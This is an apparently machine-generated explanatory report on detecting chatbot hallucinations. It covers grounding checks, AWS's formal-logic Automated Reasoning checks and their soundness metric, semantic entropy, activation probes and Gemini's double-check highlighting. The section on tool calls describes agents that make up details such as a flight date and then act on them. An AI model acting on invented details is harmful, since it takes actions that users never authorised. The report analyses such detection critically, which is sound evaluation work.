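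Adding detectors doesn't avoid this tradeoff. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) argue for several independent checks, because an error then gets through only if every check misses it. They work for FlowX.AI, which makes such a system. If two independent detectors like the one in the invented example checked every answer, and a flag from either counted, they would miss only about one error in 30, but they would also flag about 95 sound answers, and fewer than a quarter of the flags would be right. Two detectors are also rarely independent, since they often make mistakes on the same sentences.

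False alarms do less harm if the product has another answer ready. Niu and colleagues took GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses to the same tasks and chose one in which their detector had found nothing wrong. Of the chosen responses, 4.8% contained a hallucination, compared with 9.8% when they chose at random. Only two of the 450 tasks had no response that passed, so if the detector in a system like this wrongly rejects a sound answer, the user usually gets a different one.

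### Errors a check can't see

A groundedness check doesn't catch mistakes in its sources, such as an out-of-date leave allowance in the handbook. Răduță and colleagues point out that a model judge offers little protection when the search returns a plausible but wrong passage, because both the model that wrote the answer and the model judging it may accept the passage.

The search can also miss the right passage, so that a true answer looks unsupported. RAGTruth's annotators counted unsupported claims as hallucinations even when they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the data didn't mention it. This standard is reasonable for a company that wants its chatbot to keep to approved documents, but a user who takes "ungrounded" to mean "false" will reject some right answers.

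Some claims need more than one passage to support them. Suppose the handbook gives everyone 20 days of leave, and another page adds three days after five years of service. "You get 23 days" follows from the two passages together but not from either alone. Gerner and colleagues describe a method that scores a claim against one passage at a time, so it could easily flag this correct answer. A model that processes both passages together is more likely to accept it. Abbes and colleagues tested only questions that a single document could answer, and their method doesn't detect contradictions between sources.

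Amazon also sells a check that tests answers against formal rules instead of passages, which suits a calculation like this one. A groundedness check cannot work when an answer has no source documents, so a detector must rely on something else, such as signs of the model's uncertainty.

### Who sees the result

Microsoft's service and HaluGate both return their results to software, and the developer decides what the user sees. If the application blocks or corrects bad answers, users don't have to judge them. In the invented example, blocking all 72 flagged answers would reduce the error rate in the answers users see from 3% to 0.6%. Users would be right to trust the product more, but would have no help finding the six remaining errors.

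Blocking answers can also mislead customers. When the detector at LivePerson, a company that makes customer service chatbots, flags an answer, the chatbot replaces it with "I'm sorry, but I don't have that information available to me" and directs the customer to the care team. Businesses that use the chatbots can't turn the detector off. This works well when the answer is a hallucination, but if the detector flags a correct answer, the customer reads that the chatbot doesn't have information that it does have. She may give up or wait in a queue, and she can't overrule the detector because she never sees the rejected answer.

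If the application shows the answer with a flag, the user can check the claim and keep a sound answer that the detector wrongly flagged. But she has to do the checking herself, the flag may well be wrong, and in Microsoft's fast mode she gets no explanation of what the detector found.

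## Checking answers against formal rules: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, test a chatbot's answer against logical rules instead of passages of text. When the service confirms an answer, it lists the rules that prove it. But in the main published test, it confirmed only 15% of correct answers. Each proof also depends on language models correctly translating the policy and the answer into logic.

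AWS released the service in August 2025 as part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safety tools for developers that also includes the contextual grounding check. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called ARC. The test results discussed here come from a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues. Nearly all of the researchers work at AWS.

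### From a policy to a verdict

1. A developer uploads a document that contains rules, such as a staff handbook.
2. A language model goes through the document in pieces and writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic. Software then merges variables that mean the same thing.
3. An expert reviews the rules, which the service also displays as "if … then …" sentences. A report links each rule to the statements it came from.
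4. The expert tests the rules with sample questions and answers, and corrects any rule that gives the wrong result. The service can write some of these tests itself, a feature announced in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025).
5. When the chatbot answers a user, several language models (three in the published tests) separately translate the question and answer into premises and claims. Premises are the facts of the case, and claims are what the answer says follows from them.
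6. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, tests each claim. If the rules, the premises and the *opposite* of the claim can't all be true, the claim must follow. If the rules, the premises and the claim itself can't all be true, the answer contradicts the policy.

### A leave policy with two conditions

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses a rule that grants parental leave to employees who work full-time and have been there more than 12 months:

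(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

Suppose an employee writes that she has worked there for two years and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers, "Yes, you are eligible." The premise is that tenureMonths is 24, and the claim is that she is eligible. The claim is true if she works full-time and false if she works part-time, so it neither follows from the rule nor contradicts it. The solver therefore returns "Satisfiable", with one scenario in which the answer is true and another in which it is false. If the chatbot changes its answer to "Yes, if you work full-time", that condition becomes a premise and the result is "Valid".

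If she had said that she works part-time and the chatbot had still said yes, the result with this rule alone would again be "Satisfiable", rather than the "Invalid" one would expect. The rule only specifies who qualifies, not who doesn't. A human reader assumes that nobody else qualifies, but for the solver a second rule has to state this, and the expert has to notice that it is missing.

A developer can receive seven types of result:

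| Result | Meaning | AWS's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Show the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim is true in some circumstances and false in others | Add the missing condition or ask the user |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules, or the rules conflict | Ask the user to clarify, and check the rules |
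| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagreed about the meaning | Ask the user to clarify |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the processing limits | Shorten it, or tell the user that the answer could not be verified |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matched none of the policy's variables | Show the answer unchecked, or use another filter |

The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In An and colleagues' example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Entry costs $35.75 with the full senior discount. But the park sells $15 of credit for $9, and although using credit shrinks the discount, it lowers the total to $35.34. Two older Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer when asked to judge it. ARC didn't, and it returned the combination of credit and cash that would get her in. The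 answer was wrong for the visitor, who could simply buy the credit, but ARC labeled it "Satisfiable" rather than "Invalid" because the rules treated buying credit as a circumstance that might or might not hold.

### The "up to 99%" claim

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The longer launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeats the figure without naming a test set. A customer could easily take the figure to mean that the service recognises 99% of correct answers.

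The closest published figure measures something else. An and colleagues report 99.4% *soundness*, which they define as:

soundness = 1 − (faulty answers confirmed as Valid ÷ all answers checked)

Their test used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 policy documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and made 172 faulty ones by removing conditions, reversing answers or merging contradictory conditions. Another 14 questions had no answer in the documents. They ran each of the 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The first and last rows of the table are hypothetical and show soundness in extreme cases.

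| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Faulty answers confirmed (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| ARC, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| ARC, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% |
| Confirm everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% |

ARC failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers. If every unconfirmed answer counts as flagged, it caught 98% of the faulty answers, with a false alarm rate of 85%. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%.

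Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a check that confirmed every answer would have a soundness of 99%.

An and colleagues acknowledge that a check can score well on soundness by abstaining. They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. If the check doesn't confirm an answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. This defence is reasonable for a lender, which may lose far more from one false promise of a loan than from several referrals to staff.

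A user who sees a confirmed answer wants to know how likely it is to be right. ARC confirmed 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were faulty. The Claude judge confirmed 671, of which 49 (7.3%) were faulty. The judge's confirmations were only slightly more likely to be faulty, and it confirmed nearly four times as many correct answers. On this test set, ARC's mistakes do less harm overall than the judge's only if confirming a faulty answer is more than about 12 times as bad as failing to confirm a correct one.

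When a chatbot rarely makes errors, ARC's confirmation is a good reason to accept an answer, but the lack of confirmation is hardly a reason to reject one. If 30 of 1,000 answers were wrong, ARC would confirm about 145 answers at the rates from the test, and about 0.4% of those would be wrong. Of the 855 or so it didn't confirm, about 3.4% would be wrong, barely more than the 3% for all answers. An "Invalid" result is presumably much stronger evidence of an error than the other unconfirmed results, but the published figures group together every result except "Valid".

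The test was easier than real use because the researchers created the faulty answers mechanically, and they concede that these may not resemble the mistakes that language models make. But it was also harder in one way, because no expert had corrected the rules.

### Expert review and rewriting

An and colleagues tested the value of expert review on Ryanair's refund policy, using 44 correct and 18 faulty statements.

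| Rules | Correct statements confirmed (of 44) | Faulty statements confirmed (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| As the language model wrote them | 11 | 2 |
| After expert review | 20 | 0 |

Review clearly helped, but it took several hours, and the reviewers saw some of the test items while they worked. Without review, soundness was 96.8%, below the researchers' 99% target. Because there were only 18 faulty statements, even a perfect result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

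Some of the problems were in the policy itself. For example, it offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. The language model introduced another problem. The policy says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but later lists exceptions, including for people who were denied boarding. The model turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. When a test answer said that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund, the result was "Impossible", which led the reviewers to the conflicting rules.

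Some unconfirmed answers pass after the model rewrites them. The application sends the model the result and the relevant rules, the model revises its answer, and the service checks it again. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that ARC classified as valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Rewriting worked well when an answer had left out a condition, because the two scenarios show what is missing. It worked badly when the translation was ambiguous.

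Repeated attempts also give a bad answer more chances to pass, but ARC approved fewer bad answers than the other methods. On the 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents, ARC approved one answer after up to ten revisions, a panel of three language-model judges approved nine, and three other methods approved all 14.

### Where the proof stops

According to AWS's documentation, the solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation before it uses language models and "may contain errors". Requiring three models to agree removes many of these errors. It cut the number of faulty answers that ARC confirmed from 27 to 10, but also roughly halved the number of correct answers it confirmed. The models can still agree on the same misreading, in which case the solver reasons correctly from a wrong statement.

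The rules can also be wrong. If a handbook requires "at least 12 months" of employment and the language model writes the rule as "more than 12", the service will fail to confirm a correct answer to someone who has worked there for exactly a year. Rules can also go out of date, because a deployed application normally uses a fixed, numbered version of the policy. When the company changes its leave rules, the service keeps checking answers against the old ones until someone replaces them.

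A "Valid" result also assumes that what the user says is true. If the employee says that she works full-time and she doesn't, the check still returns "Valid."

The service doesn't check anything that the policy's variables don't capture. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might call this valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. It would probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but the developer has to look for that. The sample code in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* uses the worst individual result as the overall verdict, and it ranks "No translations" as better than "Valid". An answer with one proven claim and one untranslated claim therefore gets "Valid" overall.

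Research outside Amazon confirms that translation is the hard part. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates written requirements into a logic for sequences of events. Before evaluating the system, the paper discarded 48% of the existing test data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system was up to 100% accurate on the strictest remaining data, but on driving laws it was limited mainly by a lack of vocabulary for the concepts involved, much like ARC's "No translations" result.

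Expert review is the main safeguard, and it doesn't scale easily. ARC turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules. Reading them once, at a minute per rule, would take about 24 hours. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that systems like ARC leave people to settle many undecided cases, which makes the human reviewer a likely weak point. Livshits is writing about programmers who accept AI-written code without reading it. A compliance officer may be more careful but could still tire of approving rules.

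### Which products can use it

The method suits products that answer questions about written rules with clear conditions, such as rules for staff benefits, mortgage approval, insurance eligibility and refunds. A company can use it with models from suppliers other than Amazon, including OpenAI and Google. The method can't check a poem, a news summary or an answer to a general history question, because no policy determines what is correct.

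According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service supports only US English and has to check complete answers, so a chatbot can't display its text as it writes. An and colleagues put the average delay at 5 to 15 seconds, compared with 76 milliseconds for a typical HaluGate check.

Evidence from customers is mostly about speed. AWS News' *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026) summarises an AWS post reporting that Amazon Logistics cut an engineering review from eight hours to minutes. The time saved is little indication of how many errors the checks caught or missed.

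AWS has since applied the same kind of logic to the actions of AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes a service, in preview since December, that checks each agent's tool calls against policies and blocks violations. A tool call is structured data, so it should need less interpretation than a sentence. But a language model still drafts the policies, and people have to approve them.

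### What the user sees

Automated Reasoning checks never block an answer themselves, so here too the developer decides what the user sees. The employee asking about leave might see the original answer with no sign of the check, a corrected answer, or a question such as "Do you work full-time?" That question may help her more than a warning would, because she can get the right answer without having to judge a doubtful one.

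She might also see an answer that the service never checked. If a developer leaves out the tags that mark text for checking, some types of request skip the check without producing an error.

A company could also advertise the check, which AWS itself describes in strong terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promises "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. Diallo, one of the researchers behind ARC, writes of "mathematically proven results" in an AWS post. The proof shows only that a translated claim follows from translated rules, which is narrower than showing that the response is accurate.

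*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) uses the word "verified" even more loosely, for a financial assistant built at AWS. The assistant has formal rules in its instructions, but no solver checks its answers against them. It was right 94.7% of the time, so about one answer in 19 was wrong.

Neither AWS's documentation nor the ARC paper reports a test of how users respond to a label such as "mathematically verified". Such a label could make users trust an answer too much. Suppose the chatbot tells the employee that she qualifies for leave and that she will receive full pay, but the policy has no variable for pay. A label on the whole answer would appear to cover both statements when the service had proved only the first. An experiment could measure how often people accept the unchecked statement with and without the label. It could also test a narrower label, such as "Eligibility checked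 against the March 2026 leave policy, assuming you work full-time", which would let the employee notice if the policy was old or the assumption was wrong.

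## Detecting errors without a source document: semantic entropy and internal probes

People who ask a chatbot what a protein does usually don't supply a document to check the answer against, so a detector has to look for signs of error in the model itself. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it gets the same question several times. Probes are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes while it writes. Both can do much better than guessing, but semantic entropy can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, and probes often do worse on unfamiliar material.

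### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the standard account of the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to find "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run of the model might produce a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

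1. The software puts the same question to the model ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. It groups the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which another language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital.
3. It estimates the probability p of each group. The simplest version uses the group's share of the ten answers.
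4. It computes the entropy, which is minus the sum over groups of p times log p.

Suppose seven answers say G12C, two say G12D and one names a third target. The entropy is then

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers that agree have an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ have an entropy of 2.30. A product could flag any question that scores above a chosen threshold.

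The score applies to the question, not to any one answer, so a user who got one of the seven right answers would see the same flag as a user who got one of the three wrong ones. A flagged answer is therefore worth checking, but the flag alone is a poor reason to reject it.

Grouping answers by meaning detects errors much better than comparing their wording. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as a separate answer. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.698. But the software can group answers incorrectly. When one model dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put these in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

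Longer answers take more work to check, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

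### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the right answer ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Depending on the model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. A score below 0.5 means that the errors tended to look safer than the right answers, which makes sense because right answers sometimes vary and these errors, by definition, hardly do.

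The low score therefore follows almost directly from the definition. The frequency of these errors is more worrying. In tests of Qwen and Llama models on science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, sampling may miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. Its overall AUROC would be 0.81 if a fifth of all errors were self-consistent, but 0.63 if three-fifths were.

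Post-training can add to the problem by making a model's answers more uniform. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning. Many of those answers may have been right, but their semantic entropy is 0 either way, so it can't separate them from the wrong ones. In a direct comparison, the share of such questions was 1% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. But the effect varies widely between models. The share was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1% for Mistral 7B.

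*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) concludes that existing methods detect consistency rather than correctness. In one example, the researchers shuffled the options in a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base Llama 3 8B model changed its answer, while the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A consistency check would flag the first model and pass the second, and a doctor would probably find the second more persuasive.

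### Probes

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a classifier trained to predict from these activations whether the text is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. They had several open models write long, detailed answers on subjects including medicine, law and famous people. Claude then used web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or unsupported. Each probe learned to predict these labels from the activations in one of the model's last layers.

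A stronger version also adds a small set of trainable weights to the model, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This can change what the model writes, but the researchers found that penalising such changes kept the model's behaviour nearly the same and only slightly weakened detection.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows the share of invented details in long answers that each method caught when it also flagged 10% of the correct details.

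| Method | AUROC, long answers | AUROC, long medical answers | AUROC, trivia | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 72% |

The probes have an advantage over semantic entropy in this comparison because Claude labelled both their training data and the test answers. A probe can score better by learning Claude's labelling habits, including its mistakes. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors. Still, the gap on long answers is probably too large for the probes' advantage to explain all of it.

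At that false alarm rate, the probes would wrongly flag about four of the names and dates in an answer with 40 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues call the probes too unreliable for production. They tried having the model stop and decline to answer whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The probes also target invented details, so they may miss a false connection between real ones, such as crediting a real judge with another judge's ruling.

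Probes are better than sampling at detecting errors that the model repeats. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of probes trained and tested on the same kind of question fell from 0.86–0.96 on errors that varied to 0.75–0.86 on repeated errors. Adding a probe on a second model raised the AUROC on repeated errors to 0.81–0.93. The second probe helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer.

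### Invented details in tool calls

An invented detail can do more damage in an AI agent than in a chatbot, because the agent may act on it. If a user says only "I want to fly to Sydney", an agent might make up a date and book the flight. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested ways to catch invented details before the agent acts. Their own detector is a LoRA adapter that processes the tool call alongside the main model and then outputs a verdict such as "ungrounded: date".

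They compared it with semantic entropy, a simple probe, and a separate language model of similar size that they trained to judge the text. The familiar tasks resembled the training data but used new tools, while the unfamiliar ones came from another collection. The table gives the AUROC for two small agent models.

| Detector | Qwen3-4B, familiar | Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, familiar | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, unfamiliar |
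|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 | – | – |
| Simple probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Separate judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |

Semantic entropy did badly because the agent often fills the gap with the same plausible value each time. The adapter's scores of 0.966 and 0.925 are impressive, but such results can be fragile. With the second agent model, the adapter's score fell to 0.649 on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison with the simple probe is also not quite equal, because the tests of the adapter and the judge included calls to the wrong tool, which the researchers left out when testing the probe and semantic entropy.

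These results provide little evidence about factual errors. A date counts as invented here if the user never gave it, so the conversation serves as the source document. A judge that reads the conversation can do nearly as well as the adapter.

The adapter's wording itself helped the agent recover. When the system blocked a call on familiar tasks, the agent recovered 37% of the time if the message named the invented detail, compared with 24% if it was told only that it had hallucinated.

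### Transfer to new subjects

A general chatbot gets questions on every subject, so a detector trained on trivia has to work on law and medicine too. Semantic entropy has an advantage because it needs no training. The evidence is mixed on whether probes work on subjects they weren't trained on.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested detectors that rely on a few individual neurons inside the model, using five small open models. Detectors trained and tested on the same subject had an average AUROC of 0.783. When tested on a different subject, they averaged 0.563, barely better than guessing. But the six "subjects" included judging the mood of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. A wrong answer on those tasks isn't much like an invented date, so it would be surprising if one detector worked for all of them.

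By contrast, Obeso and colleagues' simple probe did as well on medical questions from a benchmark it hadn't been trained on as on its usual test questions. It even scored 0.86 on maths problems, where the mistakes are of a different kind. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 98% of the errors found on a maths benchmark to faulty reasoning, not wrong facts. The probe may have transferred so well because its training data covered a broad range of topics.

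Probe accuracy depends on the form of the text as well as its subject. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.943 on ready-made pairs of examples, but 0.477 when the researchers applied the same learned pattern to text the model had generated. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), an improved probe helped mainly on the kinds of question it was trained on, and the researchers describe reliable transfer as an open challenge.

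Even a detector that ranks answers well in a new subject may need a new threshold. *HalluScan* (2026) found hallucinations in 93% of answers to scientific questions and 2.5% of answers to common-sense ones. Thresholds set where errors were common gave an F1 of only 0.06 on the common-sense questions. Some of the low score reflects how rare errors were there, but a chatbot's users would still see the false alarms.

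### How researchers score the detectors

To evaluate a detector, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many studies use software to compare each answer with a short reference answer. The detector's score is unreliable if this comparison is unreliable.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) criticises ROUGE, a common method of labelling answers by how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer. The researchers had people check 200 answers, selected to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as errors were errors, compared with 74% for the judge. This selection exaggerates ROUGE's usual error rate, but the choice of labels sometimes had a large effect on detectors' measured performance. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words were according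 to the probabilities it assigned them, had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of Mistral's answers with ROUGE's labels, but 0.584 with the judge's.

Length explains part of the problem. A long answer shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE labelled answers of more than 100 tokens as wrong whether or not they were. A detector that responds only to length can then appear to detect errors. The answers that the judge marked wrong also tended to be longer, so length is a real but crude signal. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. Semantic entropy was among the methods that held up best when the labels changed.

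Using a language model as judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, which lies on the Seine", a judge that checks for groundedness may call the answer a hallucination because the reference doesn't support the extra detail, even though it is true.

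The human annotator found 147 of Mistral 7B's 300 answers to be sound. GPT-5.4 wrongly labelled 144 of those as hallucinations when instructed to focus on faithfulness to the reference, and 40 when instructed to look for contradictions and false details instead. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, wrongly labelling 28 under the first instructions and 24 under the second. Even a more capable judge therefore needs instructions that match what the researchers want to measure.

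AUROC figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The difference between 0.90 and 0.71 in Obeso and colleagues' study is informative because the study evaluated both methods on the same answers and labels. Comparing that 0.90 with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy shows very little.

### Cost, access and use in products

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation. Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much as generating one answer, and grouping them takes up to 18 entailment checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. A long answer with many claims multiplies this work. Token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token, takes almost no computation beyond generating a single answer. Liu found that it had an AUROC of 0.72 on maths problems but only 0.52 on the questions about misconceptions.

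Probes need almost no extra compute to run, since the model computes its activations anyway. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's adapter added less than 10 milliseconds to each tool call. Most of the effort goes into labelling the training data, though Obeso and colleagues found that data from one model could train a good probe for another.

Access is a bigger obstacle for outside developers. The simplest version of semantic entropy needs only the model's answers, so anyone who can query a chatbot can use it. A probe needs the model's activations, which are available to the company that runs the model and to anyone using an open-weight model, but not normally to a business that pays to use a closed one. Such a business could feed the finished answer through a second, open model and probe that instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) takes this approach, but it trained its probes on answers with source documents,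 and their default threshold was less suitable for new data. Running a second model also uses up some of the computation that a probe saves.

There is no published evidence that products use these methods. The papers test detectors on benchmarks, public datasets and simulated users, and none documents a chatbot that shows people a semantic entropy score or a probe's flags. Some of the researchers work for companies that could use the methods, which suggests interest but doesn't show deployment. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh are at Samsung, and *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors at Oracle Health AI, who helped to test a related score on clinical summaries. A company could also use a probe internally without telling anyone, for instance to decide when its chatbot should search the web.

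If a product did show these scores, it could accurately say "The model gave different answers to this question," which gives the user a reason to check. Labeling an answer with zero entropy "Verified" would be wrong, because the model may be repeating a mistake.

Users can also try a crude version of the method by asking the same question in several new chats. If a model gives a particular false answer 70% of the time, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of three more chats will give a different answer. If the model gives the false answer every time, asking again won't reveal the error, and the user has to check another source.

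## Google's double-check button and experiments with highlighted text

Google's Gemini app used to have a button that compared its answers with search results. It coloured statements green or orange to show whether Google had found similar text, not whether the statements were true. In the one published test of the colours' accuracy, every orange statement that the researchers could assess was correct. Google appears to have withdrawn the button in 2026. Experiments with similar highlighting suggest that it helps people when it marks actual errors, but otherwise has little effect or misleads them.

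### What the colours meant

When the user clicked "Double-check response" under an answer, the app showed progress messages such as "Searching on Google" and "Evaluating Gemini's statements" before it coloured the text, according to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a note for product designers. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* defined the colours as follows.

| Marking | Meaning | Link |
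|---|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that is likely similar to the statement | Yes, but not necessarily to a page Gemini used for its answer |
| Orange | Google Search found content that is likely different, or found nothing relevant | If available |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant to convey a fact | – |

The check skipped code and tables, and it wasn't available for answers that used extensions, which connected Gemini to other services.

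Orange and plain text each covered two situations that call for different reactions. Statements that other websites contradict are more suspect than statements that no website mentions, but both turned orange. Users could click an orange statement to see what the search had found, but plain text was harder to interpret. It might be a harmless "I hope this helps" or a drug dose that Google couldn't evaluate. Doses in a table stayed plain because the feature never checked them. A user who saw several green sentences above the table could easily assume that the table had passed too, much as people may trust unlabelled images more than they should.

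The feature worked like a groundedness check with the web as its source documents, so it could mark a popular myth green and an obscure truth orange. A green mark also didn't show where Gemini had got a claim. A second page that agrees can be better evidence than the page the model used, but many web pages copy from one another. Users had to open the link to judge whether the page was reliable or even agreed with the statement.

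Google's safety website called the feature "Built-in fact checking", which promises more than "likely similar".

### The test on cancer drugs

In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the colours on answers from June 2024. They asked Gemini four questions about each of 20 cancer drugs, such as how to store it, and repeated each question three times. They used the double-check button on all 231 answers Gemini gave, then compared the highlighted statements with fact sheets from a German university hospital. The fact sheets covered a little over half of the statements.

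| Highlight | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 981 | 4 |
| Orange | 185 | 0 |

A patient who looked up every orange statement in this table would have found no errors, because all four false statements were green. As an error detector, orange had a precision of zero and a false alarm rate of 16% among the highlighted statements. Sametinger and colleagues conclude that the colours may not indicate accuracy effectively, though they think the feature might encourage people to check.

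The test favors green highlights over orange ones because more than 99% of the assessed statements were true. Nearly all orange highlights were therefore bound to be false alarms unless Google used them very rarely. Four errors are also too few to show how many the feature would catch in worse answers. The fact sheets didn't cover another 120 orange statements, some of which may have been wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which generated the answers, is now several generations old. Orange also never officially meant "false", since it included statements for which Google had found nothing relevant.

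The study also includes an example of how a statement can match web pages and still be wrong. In 2024, the American label for the cancer drug trametinib required storage at 2 to 8 °C, while the European label specified room temperature. Advice to refrigerate the tablets would match American web pages and could well be highlighted in green, but it would contradict the official instructions for a patient in Germany.

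### An optional check, now apparently gone

Users normally had to ask for the check, so mainly people who already had some doubt used it. If users checked one answer in 20 at random, even a perfect check would have revealed only 5% of the errors. Users who were confident in a wrong answer most needed the orange highlight, but they had no reason to press the button.

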